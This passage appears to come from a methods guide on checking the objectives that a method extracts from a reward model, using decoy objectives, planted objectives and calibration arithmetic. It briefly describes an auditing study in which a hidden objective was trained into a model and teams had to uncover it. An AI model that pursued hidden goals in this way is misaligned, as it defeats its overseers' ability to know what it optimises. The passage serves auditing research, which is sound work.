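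To measure the effect for an objective about accuracy, the researcher can have one group of raters compare early and late answers without help, and another group compare them using a reference answer that an expert has checked. If the first group calls the later answer more accurate in 70% of pairs and the second group does so in 52%, most of the apparent improvement comes from how the answers sound.

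To test how confident wording affects raters, an editor can rewrite some answers to make the same claims more or less firmly. If raters give the firmer version a higher accuracy score, their scores are biased, and the difference is a rough estimate of the bias. The edits have to leave the claims unchanged, because "this may help" and "this will help" are different claims, so one could be true and the other false.

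Unlike decoys, these controls use objectives that raters may have good reason to approve. They are worth the extra effort mainly for objectives about truth, reasoning or expertise, which raters can't verify by reading alone.

### Calibrate on planted objectives

Decoys show how often raters approve of wrong objectives. To measure how often raters approve of right ones, the researcher can plant a known objective in the reward.

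A well-known example of this approach is a 2025 auditing study by Samuel Marks and others. According to Chen and colleagues, the researchers trained a hidden objective into a model, then asked separate teams to discover it using interpretability and prompting tools. The teams had a definite answer to find, so their success didn't depend on whether their explanation sounded convincing. A calibration study needs many hidden objectives, because an approval rate can't be calculated from one.

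Researchers can plant an objective in several ways. Chen and colleagues rewarded known objectives directly in controlled experiments, and also trained a reward model on preferences for responses that were "friendly, witty, funny, and humorous, like a close friend". The second method is closer to real use because the objective passes through a learned model, but that model may also learn something else from the data. Wang and colleagues injected artificial biases to check how many their method could recover.

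One of Chen and colleagues' controlled runs would make a good test for raters. The reward consisted of thoroughness, ethical behaviour and clarity, but the researchers asked Obj-Disco for five objectives. In paraphrase, it returned these:

- give fuller and more detailed responses
- make fewer harmful or unsuitable suggestions
- explain things more clearly and precisely
- show users more empathy
- ask more follow-up questions tailored to the user

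The first three match the planted objectives well. The last two were not part of the reward, though they sound just as reasonable. Chen and colleagues suggest that these two may be related to the planted objectives or be narrower versions of them. The policy may have become more empathetic as a side effect of becoming more thorough. Raters who approved all five might therefore have judged the policy's behaviour correctly but mistaken two unrewarded objectives for rewarded ones.

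Extra objectives like these make good decoys because the method itself produced them, so they are likely to resemble its real mistakes more closely than decoys a researcher would invent. Before using them, the researcher should check that the reward doesn't change when only empathy or only the number of follow-up questions changes.

A calibration study should plant pleasant, unpleasant and absurd objectives at different strengths, and record separately whether the extraction method found each one and whether raters approved its description. If the researcher plants 20 objectives, the method recovers 14 and raters approve 9 of those, only 45% of the planted objectives end up on the approved list. The method misses six and the raters reject five, so improving only one of the two would still leave many missing.

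The approval rate for recovered planted objectives is the missing number in the example at the start of this section. If raters approve 90% of planted objectives, 60% of decoys and 80% of extracted objectives, the estimated share of extracted objectives that are right is $(0.8-0.6)/(0.9-0.6)$, or 67%.

With 100 independent judgements of each kind, the 95% interval for that estimate runs from about 36% to 98%, mainly because raters barely distinguish planted objectives from decoys. If better instructions reduced their approval of decoys to 20%, their approval of the same extracted objectives would fall to about 67%. The estimate would still be 67%, but its interval would narrow to between 52% and 81%. Helping raters reject decoys can therefore make the estimate more precise even though it lowers the approval rate.

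The calculation also assumes that raters treat planted objectives like real ones. Planted objectives are often cleaner and stronger than real ones, so raters may recognise them more easily. If raters would approve only 80% of the real objectives that are right, the same data would imply that every extracted objective is right. The researcher should plant some weak objectives by mixing them into an ordinary reward model's score, and report how the estimate changes across the range of approval rates these objectives receive.
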